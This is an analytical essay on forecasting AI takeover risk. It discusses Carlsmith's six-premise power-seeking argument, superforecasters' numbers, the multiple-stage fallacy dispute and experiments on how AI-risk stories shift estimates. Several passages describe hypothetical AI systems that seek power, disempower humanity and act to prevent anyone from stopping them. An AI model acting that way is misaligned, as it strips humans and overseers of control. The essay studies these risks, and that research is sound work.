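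Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI systems taking control of the future, and the median for those three together was 50%. So AI takeover made up only about half of what these researchers meant by an AI catastrophe. Readers can easily miss this when someone compares the 10% with an estimate from a question about takeover.

The definition was also unclear. Clarke and his colleagues counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader noticed that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AGI would have prevented had it been built in time. The team replied that they had meant to include such cases, but agreed that it was unclear whether respondents had understood this. Their best guess was that most hadn't considered it. Another reader objected to combining the risks of too much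 AI and too little AI in one estimate, because they call for opposite responses.

A respondent who noticed the nuclear case should have given a higher probability to catastrophe, and probably to "other" as well, but the results can't show who noticed it. Clarke and his colleagues also warned that some people may have read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction" despite the written definition, because respondents often skip definitions.

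#### A definition that forecasters can score

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organises forecasting tournaments and studies of expert disagreement, wanted a stricter definition that a judge could later use to decide whether the event had happened. In a project that brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't, its researchers first tried to stay close to Ord's definition. After several interviews with experts, they still had no satisfactory test for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They settled on extinction and unrecoverable collapse, which their more worried advisers thought would cover enough of the risk.

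The stricter definition makes the forecasts easier to compare, but it doesn't clearly cover a takeover that leaves people alive and comfortable with no say in anything. A critic who thought such a takeover should count suggested asking whether the AIs in charge could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The Institute found the suggestion helpful. The critic then added that a decision by people to hand power to AI successors should count only if the AIs turned out to have values those people would regret. The critic thought it unfortunate that the definition had to be so complicated.

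The choice of definition can matter more than it seems. Accepting this suggestion would add an alternative with "or", so it could raise the correct probability but not lower it. The researcher who gave 35% to takeover and about 9% to takeover followed by extinction would give nearly four times as high an answer if the question counted every takeover instead of only those followed by extinction.

### What disagreement between respondents shows

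Grace and colleagues observe that when people give very different answers to a question, few of them can be close to the truth. This is right if they all answered the same question, but in the invented example the answers range from 3.6% to 15% and could all be correct.

Differences between groups are hard to interpret for the same reason. On the three extinction questions together, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10%, while those from Europe and North America gave 5%. Researchers educated in Asia may think advanced AI is more dangerous, or they may have given a higher probability only because they expect the danger sooner, since they also expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than the others. Translation could matter as well, since "disempowerment" is an awkward word even for native speakers.

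Agreement between the medians is also hard to interpret. The median answer for an extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It was also 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, with or without a 100-year deadline. AI Impacts treats this as a sign that the result is robust. If respondents think HLMI is very likely within a century, their answers to these questions should be close, and rounding could make them identical. But the same pattern would also appear if many respondents use 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth taking seriously" and pay little attention to the details of the question. The means and the share of respondents answering 10% or more did change with the wording, so at least some respondents were paying attention to it.

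Randomly assigning respondents to different wordings shows how the wording affects a group's answers, but not what any one respondent assumed. Respondents' comments on Bensinger's survey do show some individuals' assumptions, but only a few people chose to write them, and they may have been the ones who found the question most confusing.

Still, unstated conditions can't explain all the disagreement. One person in Bensinger's survey answered about 2% to both questions but put the chance of humans achieving AGI at about 94%, so assuming AGI would barely change the 2%. Another answered 98% and 96%, and the lowest figure they gave for the second question under a different reading was 85%. These two people's answers stay far apart under every reading either of them mentioned. They disagree about what would happen once AGI exists, and collecting only one number from each of them isn't enough to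 show at which step they start to disagree.

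## Forecasts built up step by step

We can find out where two people start to disagree about AI takeover by asking each of them for a probability at every step. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, split the argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the estimates. Many other people have since given their own probabilities for his premises, and some of them think the method makes catastrophe look much less likely than it is.

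### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. It makes plans, carries them out, and has a reasonably accurate picture of what it could do with power over people.

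| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Probability of the argument so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
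| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first five premises together amount to an AI takeover, and the sixth concerns how bad it would be. Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new numbers for the premises.

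He warns readers not to put much weight on the 5%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The 65% for the first premise dates from April 2021 and would surely be higher now, but raising it to 100% would bring the product to only 7.9%, because most of the reduction comes from the later premises.

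These premises are much broader than the events of a takeover story, but together they still form a scenario, and the same catastrophe could happen even if some of them were false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, though he would add only a percentage point or two for the routes it leaves out. He thinks the estimate could also be too high, because the whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks visions of the future of this type are generally wrong.

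### Other people's numbers

Asking for each step separately can reveal disagreements that a single number would hide. Two reviewers of Carlsmith's report each put the overall risk at 2%. One gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance of the trillion-dollar damage if the first three premises were true. The other gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises.

The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The lowest came from a reviewer who gave 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth.

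Open Philanthropy also wanted the views of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the work with Good Judgment, a forecasting company. The superforecasters first answered on their own, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, and could revise their forecasts in a final round in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports the medians of their last forecasts:

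| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which say that companies will be able to build APS systems, will want to, and will find it much harder to make safe ones than ones that are tempting to use. Together these premises multiply to 42% on the superforecasters' numbers and 21% on his. But the superforecasters thought people would probably prevent great damage, and would almost certainly recover from any that occurred.

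Carlsmith says this made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but that he hasn't moved heavily towards theirs. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, and he isn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions so many years away. He also thinks the last premise is largely a matter of ethics, where a good forecasting record doesn't help. That is a fair point, but replacing their 40% with his 95% would only raise their product from 0.2% to 0.5%. Most of the disagreement is over the fourth and fifth premises, where a forecaster's judgement ought to count for more.

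### Three answers from the same forecasters

The superforecasters also estimated the probability of all six premises together. Their median was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their medians for the individual premises. In a later set of questions, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that someone builds AGI by 2070. Someone quoting "the superforecasters' estimate" could therefore choose 0.2%, 1% or 6%.

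The 6% is conditional on AGI by 2070, to which the superforecasters gave a 40% chance. Multiplying the two gives about a 2.4% chance of AGI by 2070 followed by a catastrophe. This is still more than 1%, but it covers another 130 years and includes catastrophes that don't follow the six premises. The definitions also differ. The superforecasters thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070, and Carlsmith wonders whether the two definitions differ enough to justify that.

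It is harder to explain the gap between 0.2% and 1%, because both numbers are for the same event. One possible cause is that multiplying medians doesn't generally give a median, even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Here is an invented example with two premises:

| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
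| Median | 10% | 10% | 8% |

The medians for the two premises multiply to 1%, but the median answer for both together is 8%. With other numbers, the product could be too high instead. The product would be exactly right if the forecasters ranked in the same order on every premise, because the same person would then give the median each time. So the gap could exist because different superforecasters were optimistic about different premises.

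The other possibility is that individual superforecasters gave overall estimates higher than the product of their own probabilities for the premises. They might have been allowing for premises that tend to be true together, or they might have regarded 1% as the lowest number worth writing down. Or splitting the argument may have pushed their answers for the premises too low. Good Judgment asked them in its survey whether multiplying the premises gave a significantly different answer from estimating the whole directly and, if so, in which direction. Carlsmith quotes the question in a footnote but doesn't summarise the replies.

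Those replies couldn't settle the matter anyway, because everyone had worked through the premises before estimating the overall probability. A better test would give the six premises to one randomly chosen group and only the conclusion to another.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The superforecasters' question refers to an error that Yudkowsky named in 2016, soon after seeing a famous forecast go wrong. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver wrote that to win the Republican nomination for president, Donald Trump would have to get through six stages, including closer scrutiny, the first primaries and the accumulation of delegates. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each stage, which made his chance of winning the nomination 1/64, or about 2%.

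By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky objects to the 50% for each of the later stages. A candidate who has survived four stages that were supposed to stop him is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the fifth should be much better than they seemed at the start. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that 2% was a crazy estimate in August, since Trump's success surprised many people.

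In principle, conditional probabilities solve this problem. Yudkowsky thinks that people who know they should use them still don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than being surprised does.

A forecaster may need to adjust her probabilities for later stages by a surprising amount. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the pessimists are right about AI. If they are right, each of six stages has a 95% chance of going badly, and if they are wrong, each has a 30% chance. At the start, she should give each stage a 36.5% chance of going badly. Multiplying six of those together gives 0.24%. But each stage that goes badly is evidence for the pessimists. After the first, her probability for the second should be 47%, and for the remaining four it should be 64%, 81%, 90% and 93%. The correct product is 7.4%, about thirty times as high. If she conditioned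 on the earlier stages but raised her later probabilities only to 60%, her product would still be far too low.

People's reluctance to give extreme answers can have the same effect. If a claim has a 90% chance of being true, and someone splits it into ten equally likely stages, each stage needs a conditional probability of 99%. A forecaster who thinks 99% sounds overconfident and says 95% for each will end up at 60%. Yudkowsky warns that studying the dangers of overconfidence can make this worse, and that anyone who wants to doubt a claim will be tempted to think of more stages. The markets' 74% for Trump's last two stages must have meant something like 90% for one and 80% for the other, and few people would have dared to give such numbers without a market to point to.

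The last problem is that some stages may not be necessary. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but according to Arbital's encyclopaedia article *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that there was no fight.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith gave both a six-premise and a three-premise version of his argument, and his 5% estimate lies between those two figures. Soares worries that the estimate mostly reflects the multi-stage method. His own numbers for the three-premise version are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

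Soares then tried the experiment on himself. He guessed that he would give a lower answer for the six-premise version, quickly picked numbers for it, and got 69%. That version adds the condition that there are strong incentives to build APS systems, but Soares had given that condition 100%, so on his own view it should not have lowered his answer. The drop looks like a real effect of adding stages, though it was small and came from one person who expected it.

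### In defence of stages

The chain rule is valid, so multiplying conditional probabilities is not itself a mistake. If the resulting estimate is too low, either at least one of those probabilities is too low or the stages describe only one route to the outcome. A critic needs to identify the faulty probability or the missing route and explain the error, rather than just count the stages and call the estimate a fallacy.

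Yudkowsky came close to doing that with his second example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". It was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work and a future society could revive someone frozen after death. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that all his probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote, and that he had seen only one likely route to revival. He also denied looking for reasons to doubt, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the number had been high enough. He conceded that an early version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they had a 75% chance of preventing revival, which he had since corrected.

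Kaufman's broader defence is that estimating in stages often works. To predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy something, businesses routinely estimate the share who get through each step on the way. He says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. He is right, but a business can usually measure each step on thousands of customers. Nobody can do that for the disempowerment of humanity, and the errors of imagination Yudkowsky describes matter most when there is nothing to measure.

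Forecasters of world politics may be a better comparison. In discussions of Yudkowsky's post and of Carlsmith's draft, people who had taken part in forecasting tournaments said that good forecasters often break questions into steps. One said that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that going through what would have to happen first usually lowers the estimate. He thought he had never used more than four steps for a question.

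The Trump example is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky chose it because the forecast had failed, and a good method for estimating small probabilities will sometimes give 2% to things that happen. Comparing 25% with 74% is also slightly unfair to Silver. His estimate for the last two stages assumed only that Trump had got through the first four, while market prices in March also reflected how well he had done in them.

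Reluctance to give extreme numbers can raise the result as well as lower it, because it pulls unlikely stages up and likely ones down. Suppose that people's answers move a tenth of the way towards 50%. Six stages with a true probability of 95% each should multiply to 74%, but will come out at 55%. Six stages with a true probability of 20% each should multiply to 0.006%, but will come out at 0.015%, more than twice as high. So the bias makes a story look too unlikely only if most of its stages are likely. We can't tell from the number of premises whether Carlsmith's 5% is too low. We would need to know whether the right conditional probabilities are closer to Soares's 95% or to the superforecasters' 5%.

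Carlsmith had discussed the multiple-stage fallacy in his report. He accepted that people find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, and that more premises may mean lower answers. But he pointed out that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go as described. His three-premise version multiplies to 4.6%, almost the same as the 5.1% from six, when Soares's rule of thumb would predict an answer eight times as high. This isn't strong evidence that he avoided the bias, since he was trying to keep the two versions consistent. (They aren't perfectly consistent. The three-premise version requires less to happen, so it should get the higher number, although he says that differences this small are noise.)

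In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argues that some claims do consist of many separate conditions. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery next New Year's Day and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should split the prediction into its parts and multiply their probabilities. A good argument has as many premises as there are separate things to be uncertain about, and if a common cause links several of them, that cause should be its own premise. In the Trump case, that premise might have been that he was a very effective campaigner. For AI takeover, Carlsmith suggests a sudden and concentrated jump in AI capabilities, or society being generally incompetent at dealing with such problems.

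This seems the right way to fix the problem in the example of the pessimists. A forecaster who first asks whether the pessimists are right, and then estimates the stages separately for each answer, gets 7.4% without imagining six surprises in a row. But this only works if she thinks of the common cause. Carlsmith had already done some of this rethinking. He told Soares he was considering raising the probability of his fifth premise, because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may be one in which it can also disempower everyone.

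### Does survival need everything to go right?

Multiplying probabilities makes an outcome look unlikely when we describe it as a series of conditions that must all hold. Carlsmith described catastrophe that way, so survival came out at 95%. He also wrote "positive" versions of his argument, in which the premises are that things go well and any one of them is enough to save us. These versions are the same calculation with every number subtracted from 100%, and Soares says they don't address his objection at all.

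He proposes treating survival as a conjunction instead. Suppose that for humanity to reach 2070 alive, we need all three of the following:

- at least 20 years to prepare
- a fairly easy technical problem
- a research culture that takes the problem seriously and is competent to solve it

Someone trying to sound moderate might give the three conditions for survival probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares says these aren't his own numbers. He wants forecasters to write out both the argument that catastrophe requires many things to happen and the argument that survival does, then explain how both can be right.

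Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. Humanity might survive with only ten years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If so, 22.5% is only the chance of surviving by that route, just as Carlsmith's own 5% is only the chance of catastrophe by the route he described. Each figure is then a lower bound on the probability of its outcome. Together they put the chance of catastrophe between 5% and 77.5%, which is probably correct but too wide a range to be very useful.

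Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, makes a more specific argument for thinking about survival. He compares it to playing a board game in which players aim for a position that will be hard to lose from. For AI, this would be a world where nobody is going to release a system that takes over. He thinks asking how catastrophe might happen leads people to imagine one system, or a few, and to forget how many developers there could be. Suppose 20 developers each independently have a 5% chance of releasing such a system. Anyone who thinks about only one of them will feel fairly safe, but the chance that at least one does so is 64%. Lifland's own numbers for the six premises multiply to 30%.

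Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would involve too many other issues, such as people misusing AI that works as intended. But he agreed that we need to reach a point where no developer deploys a system that disempowers humanity.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but they reach the opposite structure from Soares. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive over the next few thousand years:

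- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- We reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy us.

Any one of these is enough, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets 66%, and an optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%. The optimist therefore considers destruction 6,561 times less likely than the pessimist does, but survival only about three times as likely, at 99.99% compared with 34%. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply the 6,561 figure to survival.

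They count near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice as destruction, but not AI merely holding political power, so their estimate leaves out some of what other people call takeover. They conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because a lower estimate requires great confidence in particular survival stories. For example, someone who gives an 80% chance to a scientific barrier or a ban must still give AI at least a 75% chance of being safe without one to keep the risk at or below 5%.

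Asking for survival stories is useful because people who dismiss takeover stories as speculative then have to say what will happen instead. But the arithmetic can be abused in the same way as Carlsmith's. Adding a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working would halve the risk to 3.1%, and an optimist could keep inventing more. Carlsmith's estimate is too low if it leaves out a route to catastrophe, whereas the estimate by Cappelen and colleagues is too high if it leaves out a way to survive.

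Logic alone doesn't determine which structure is correct. Multiplying the probabilities of failure makes sense when any one of several safeguards could save us, because catastrophe then requires all of them to fail. But if there are several dangers and any one could destroy us, we have to avoid them all to survive. The world probably has some of both. A ban on dangerous AI would protect us from every developer, but without a ban, safety methods have to work for every developer who matters. A forecast could allow for this by treating the two cases separately, as a tree of conditional questions does.

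### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

The same dispute came up again in 2026, over a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The review lists five ways in which humanity might avoid catastrophe from misaligned AI. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the numbers in a long reply:

| How we might avoid catastrophe | Probability, if the earlier ones fail | Chance of catastrophe that remains |
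|---|---|---|
| We never build superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better ways to make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead us to shut dangerous AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat us | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy. He had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed, and he argued that people can also go wrong by failing to multiply. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who wins the early stages will probably win the rest, whereas better methods might still make AI safe after ordinary training has failed. He noted that even if each of five stages has a 90% chance of failure, the chance that all five fail is only 59%.

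Harms agrees that reasoning in stages can be sound, but says that claiming to have conditioned on the earlier stages doesn't mean you have. His best evidence is the third stage, which assumes that ordinary training has failed, even though several of its reasons for optimism involve more training of the same kind. If the same evidence supports both stages, it lowers the risk estimate twice. Harms asks why Bentham's Bulldog didn't combine the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success.

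Dividing the safeguards into stages affects the estimate. Few people would readily give a 91% chance that "we will find a way to make superintelligent AI safe", but two successive 70% chances, which combine to 91%, sound moderate. If Bentham's Bulldog had given a single combined stage 70% and left his other numbers alone, his estimate would have been 8.6% instead of 2.6%. This is the multiple-stage fallacy that Yudkowsky described, except that the stages here are safeguards.

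Harms may have misread part of the review. He took the second stage to be about one training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an AI learns from people's ratings of its answers. A reader suggested that Bentham's Bulldog had meant ordinary safety methods in general. Harms accepted that this reading would undermine many of his criticisms of that stage. But it would strengthen his point about double counting, because it would leave even fewer new methods for the third stage.

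Bentham's Bulldog also wrote that many steps in the argument for doom are considerably uncertain on an outside view, meaning a judgement based on how such things usually go. Harms replies with a calculation that makes doom likely instead. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. A forecaster who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might find a 99% chance of surviving that year reasonable. If he gives the same estimate for every year, he ends up with a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Harms doesn't believe this calculation, but uses it to show that a sensible-sounding number for a single stage, chosen without thinking about what that stage would be like, can produce almost any total.

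He also lists routes to catastrophe that the five stages miss. A single rogue AI might hold humanity hostage with a biological weapon even if most superintelligent AIs are safe, or people might gradually give up control to keep up with their competitors. Or someone might deliberately use an obedient AI to do something terrible. Bentham's Bulldog had considered that last possibility separately and given it 8%, compared with the 2.6% for misaligned AI that came from his five stages. If the two risks don't overlap, his estimate for any AI catastrophe should be close to 11%.

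## What reading an AI risk story does to people's estimates

Bentham's Bulldog and Carlsmith's superforecasters worked out their estimates one step at a time. Most people with a view on AI takeover have instead read an article, watched a video or heard a talk. Several researchers have measured how these affect people's opinions, but most asked how worried people were, and only a few asked for a probability.

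### Talks, videos and arguments

In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. In each survey, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

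The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each range as its midpoint. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after reading, 6 chose a lower one and 54 didn't change. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject chose a higher range and none chose a lower one, while 2 of the 10 self-described experts chose a lower range and none chose a higher one. People also became more confident in their answers, and the newcomers' confidence rose most.

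Newcomers had the most to learn, so this result is roughly what we would expect if the event gave people information. They may also have been the most willing to defer to the speaker. There was no control group, and one of the two men running the survey had just argued for a high estimate for an hour. Another 40 people completed the first survey but not the second, and they may have liked the talk less. The event was mostly argument and discussion, so we can learn little from it about the effect of a story.

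Georgiadis's *Paper Summary* describes a larger study of the same type for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks. Ten groups of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands each read a news article or watched a video about the dangers of AI. Their average estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles. A reader who looked through the material thought that longer items had produced larger increases. Longer items probably contain more detail, but they also contain more arguments. Georgiadis suggested that later research study length and narrative.

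This study had no control group either. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggests why a control group matters. The group asked about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, how likely very advanced AI is to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment if humanity develops it. Each person then read one argument, rated it and answered the question again.

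Some of the arguments were chains of conditions much like Carlsmith's. One, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, goes roughly as follows: people will build AI systems that pursue goals, they will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, the systems will be highly competent, and so AI will control the future. A list of counterarguments follows, including that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

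In the first round, 21 of the people who saw an argument with its counterarguments lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. Many of these people said they had found the argument fairly compelling. In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

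Support theory predicts a difference in this direction, since counterarguments support the alternative. But the comparison is between separate rounds, not randomly assigned groups. The result in the main round is also weak. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to move in either direction, a split as uneven as 20% to 15% would happen about one time in fifteen.

AI Impacts included a control argument that it presented to some people as a case that AI might threaten humanity, but the argument said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Of the eleven arguments, it ranked third from last at raising estimates, yet people found it the third most compelling. People's ratings of an argument were therefore a poor guide to whether it had given them a reason to worry.

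The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. They changed their estimates much more often with a slider than with a text box or buttons, probably because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. Buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" seem to have encouraged lower initial answers. Some of the movement in any before-and-after survey is therefore noise. But noise should move estimates in both directions, so it probably can't explain the average increases of six or seven points at Harvard and in Georgiadis's study. Those increases could come from persuasion or from a wish to give the answer the researchers seemed to want.

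The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included the claim that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". One reader pointed out that the median estimate in the polls was already 11%, so people who moved towards the experts' figure would often have lowered their estimates. A detail meant to make a risk more credible can lower people's estimates if it is a number below what they already believe.

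### Vivid stories

Tabi Ward and colleagues tested the effect of vividness directly. They wrote short stories about four AI risks: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. They gave one story to each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and measured their concern about AI before and after.

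Every story raised concern, and the versions with individual victims raised it more. Readers also rated those versions as more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for the added concern. The most compelling story was about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. It was the only one set in the future, and the others were based on news reports.

Ward's team measured concern and didn't ask for probabilities, so the result isn't an example of the conjunction fallacy, though it is easy to mistake for one. A story about a particular person dying of a nerve agent is more specific than a warning about AI and chemical weapons, but concern doesn't have to obey the conjunction rule. A reader might be more upset by one death than by a statistic while giving the same probabilities as before.

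AI experts may be harder to move. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 of them how far they agreed with nine statements, such as that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Field then randomly gave each of them one of four readings:

- an excerpt on AI alignment by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher
- Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies
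- a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk

When they rated the statements again afterwards, their concern had increased slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The vivid scenario had about the same effect as the *WIRED* article. When asked what was wrong with the reading, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

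Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, Field could have missed a small or moderate effect. The texts also differed in their authors, subjects and arguments, so even a clear difference in their effects wouldn't have shown that vividness caused it. And Field had the experts rate statements about beliefs, such as whether we can always turn AI off, on a five-point scale instead of asking for probabilities.

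Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) controlled their texts better in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by editing the same articles into two versions, one that described AI in human terms ("how they think and make the decisions they do") and one that didn't. The two versions had much the same effect on readers' opinions. A separate group of 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The result for fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive.

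What a text claims seems to matter more than whether it makes AI sound like a person. Writing that an AI "schemes" may not raise readers' estimates much more than writing that it "produces plans that conflict with instructions". This doesn't show how details like bribed engineers and blackouts affect estimates, though, because those add claims rather than just change the wording.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the largest experiment, which consisted of three studies with 10,800 people in total. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, or to read nothing. In two of the studies, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point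 scale. On a ten-point version of the scale, the result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The question about capability asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. This combines two judgments, since someone could think AI capable of destroying humanity without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and added separate scales for likelihood and impact. But these scales ran from 1 to 10, so we can't tell whether a person who moved from 3 to 4 had gone from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 30%.

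### Longer descriptions

The study closest to a test of added detail also measured concern. In *Study Report*, written for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 people in the United States to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 to 4. A random half saw a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the other half saw the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples.

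The longer description of superintelligence was close to a takeover story. It described a billion AIs, each smarter than the smartest human, with a goal such as making as much money as possible. The AIs might have to take over every resource on the planet to achieve that goal, and would want to prevent anyone from stopping them.

Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the group that saw the long descriptions, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Travis M. goes too far in concluding that researchers who give people more detail are unlikely to distort their results much. In the same study, being a woman predicted 0.25 points more concern. Travis M. treats that as a small but real difference, and 0.14 is more than half of it. The comparison also averages over all 16 problems, so the long description of superintelligence might have had a large effect even if the one of low-quality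 AI content had none.

A team at the University of California, Merced, came close to testing the effect of added detail by varying one detail, the date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the team told random groups that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030, 2060 or at no stated time. People told that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed. But the story attributed the date to experts, so readers were more likely to accept it as fact than to ask how likely it was.

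The design of *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) was closer still. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios about an imaginary AI tool. Some people read only how someone used the tool, and others also read how it failed, so the two versions differed as "A" and "A and B" do. The researchers asked the second group how likely the scenario was, but asked the first group whether they had encountered anything similar. If they had asked both groups for the likelihood, they could have tested whether the extra condition raised people's estimates, though only for ordinary failures and not for a takeover.

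*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot study in which 42 people from a LessWrong chat group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half, chosen at random, first considered an imaginary crisis caused by AI, and the result suggests that this raised their estimates. The sample is tiny, and the study compared a story with no story, so it did not test the effect of added detail. It is still a useful warning that a frightening scenario may make people expect a sensible response.

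### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared probability estimates from randomly assigned groups who read the same takeover story with more or fewer conditions. The closest is the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which added a cause or a deadline to a one-sentence question.

The experiment would not be hard to run. One group could read that a company trains an AI more capable than its supervisors, and that the AI gains control over humanity's future. A second group could read the longer version, with the Chinese company, the bribed engineer and the blackout. Both groups would then estimate the probability that everything in their story happens by 2100. If the second group gave higher estimates, the added conditions would have raised the estimates when they should have lowered them.

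The longer story might also seem more serious just because it is longer. To check this, a third group could read the short story padded to the same length with sentences that add no conditions, such as an explanation of what it means to train an AI. It would also help to use several sets of details, because the laboratory experiments suggest that details which fit the story should mislead people more than odd ones. With a single story, we couldn't tell whether the result depended on something particular to it, such as the engineers.

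Everyone should then estimate the probability of AI takeover by any route, to check whether new information could explain any higher estimates for the longer story. A fourth group, who read no story, would show whether reading a story changed estimates of takeover.

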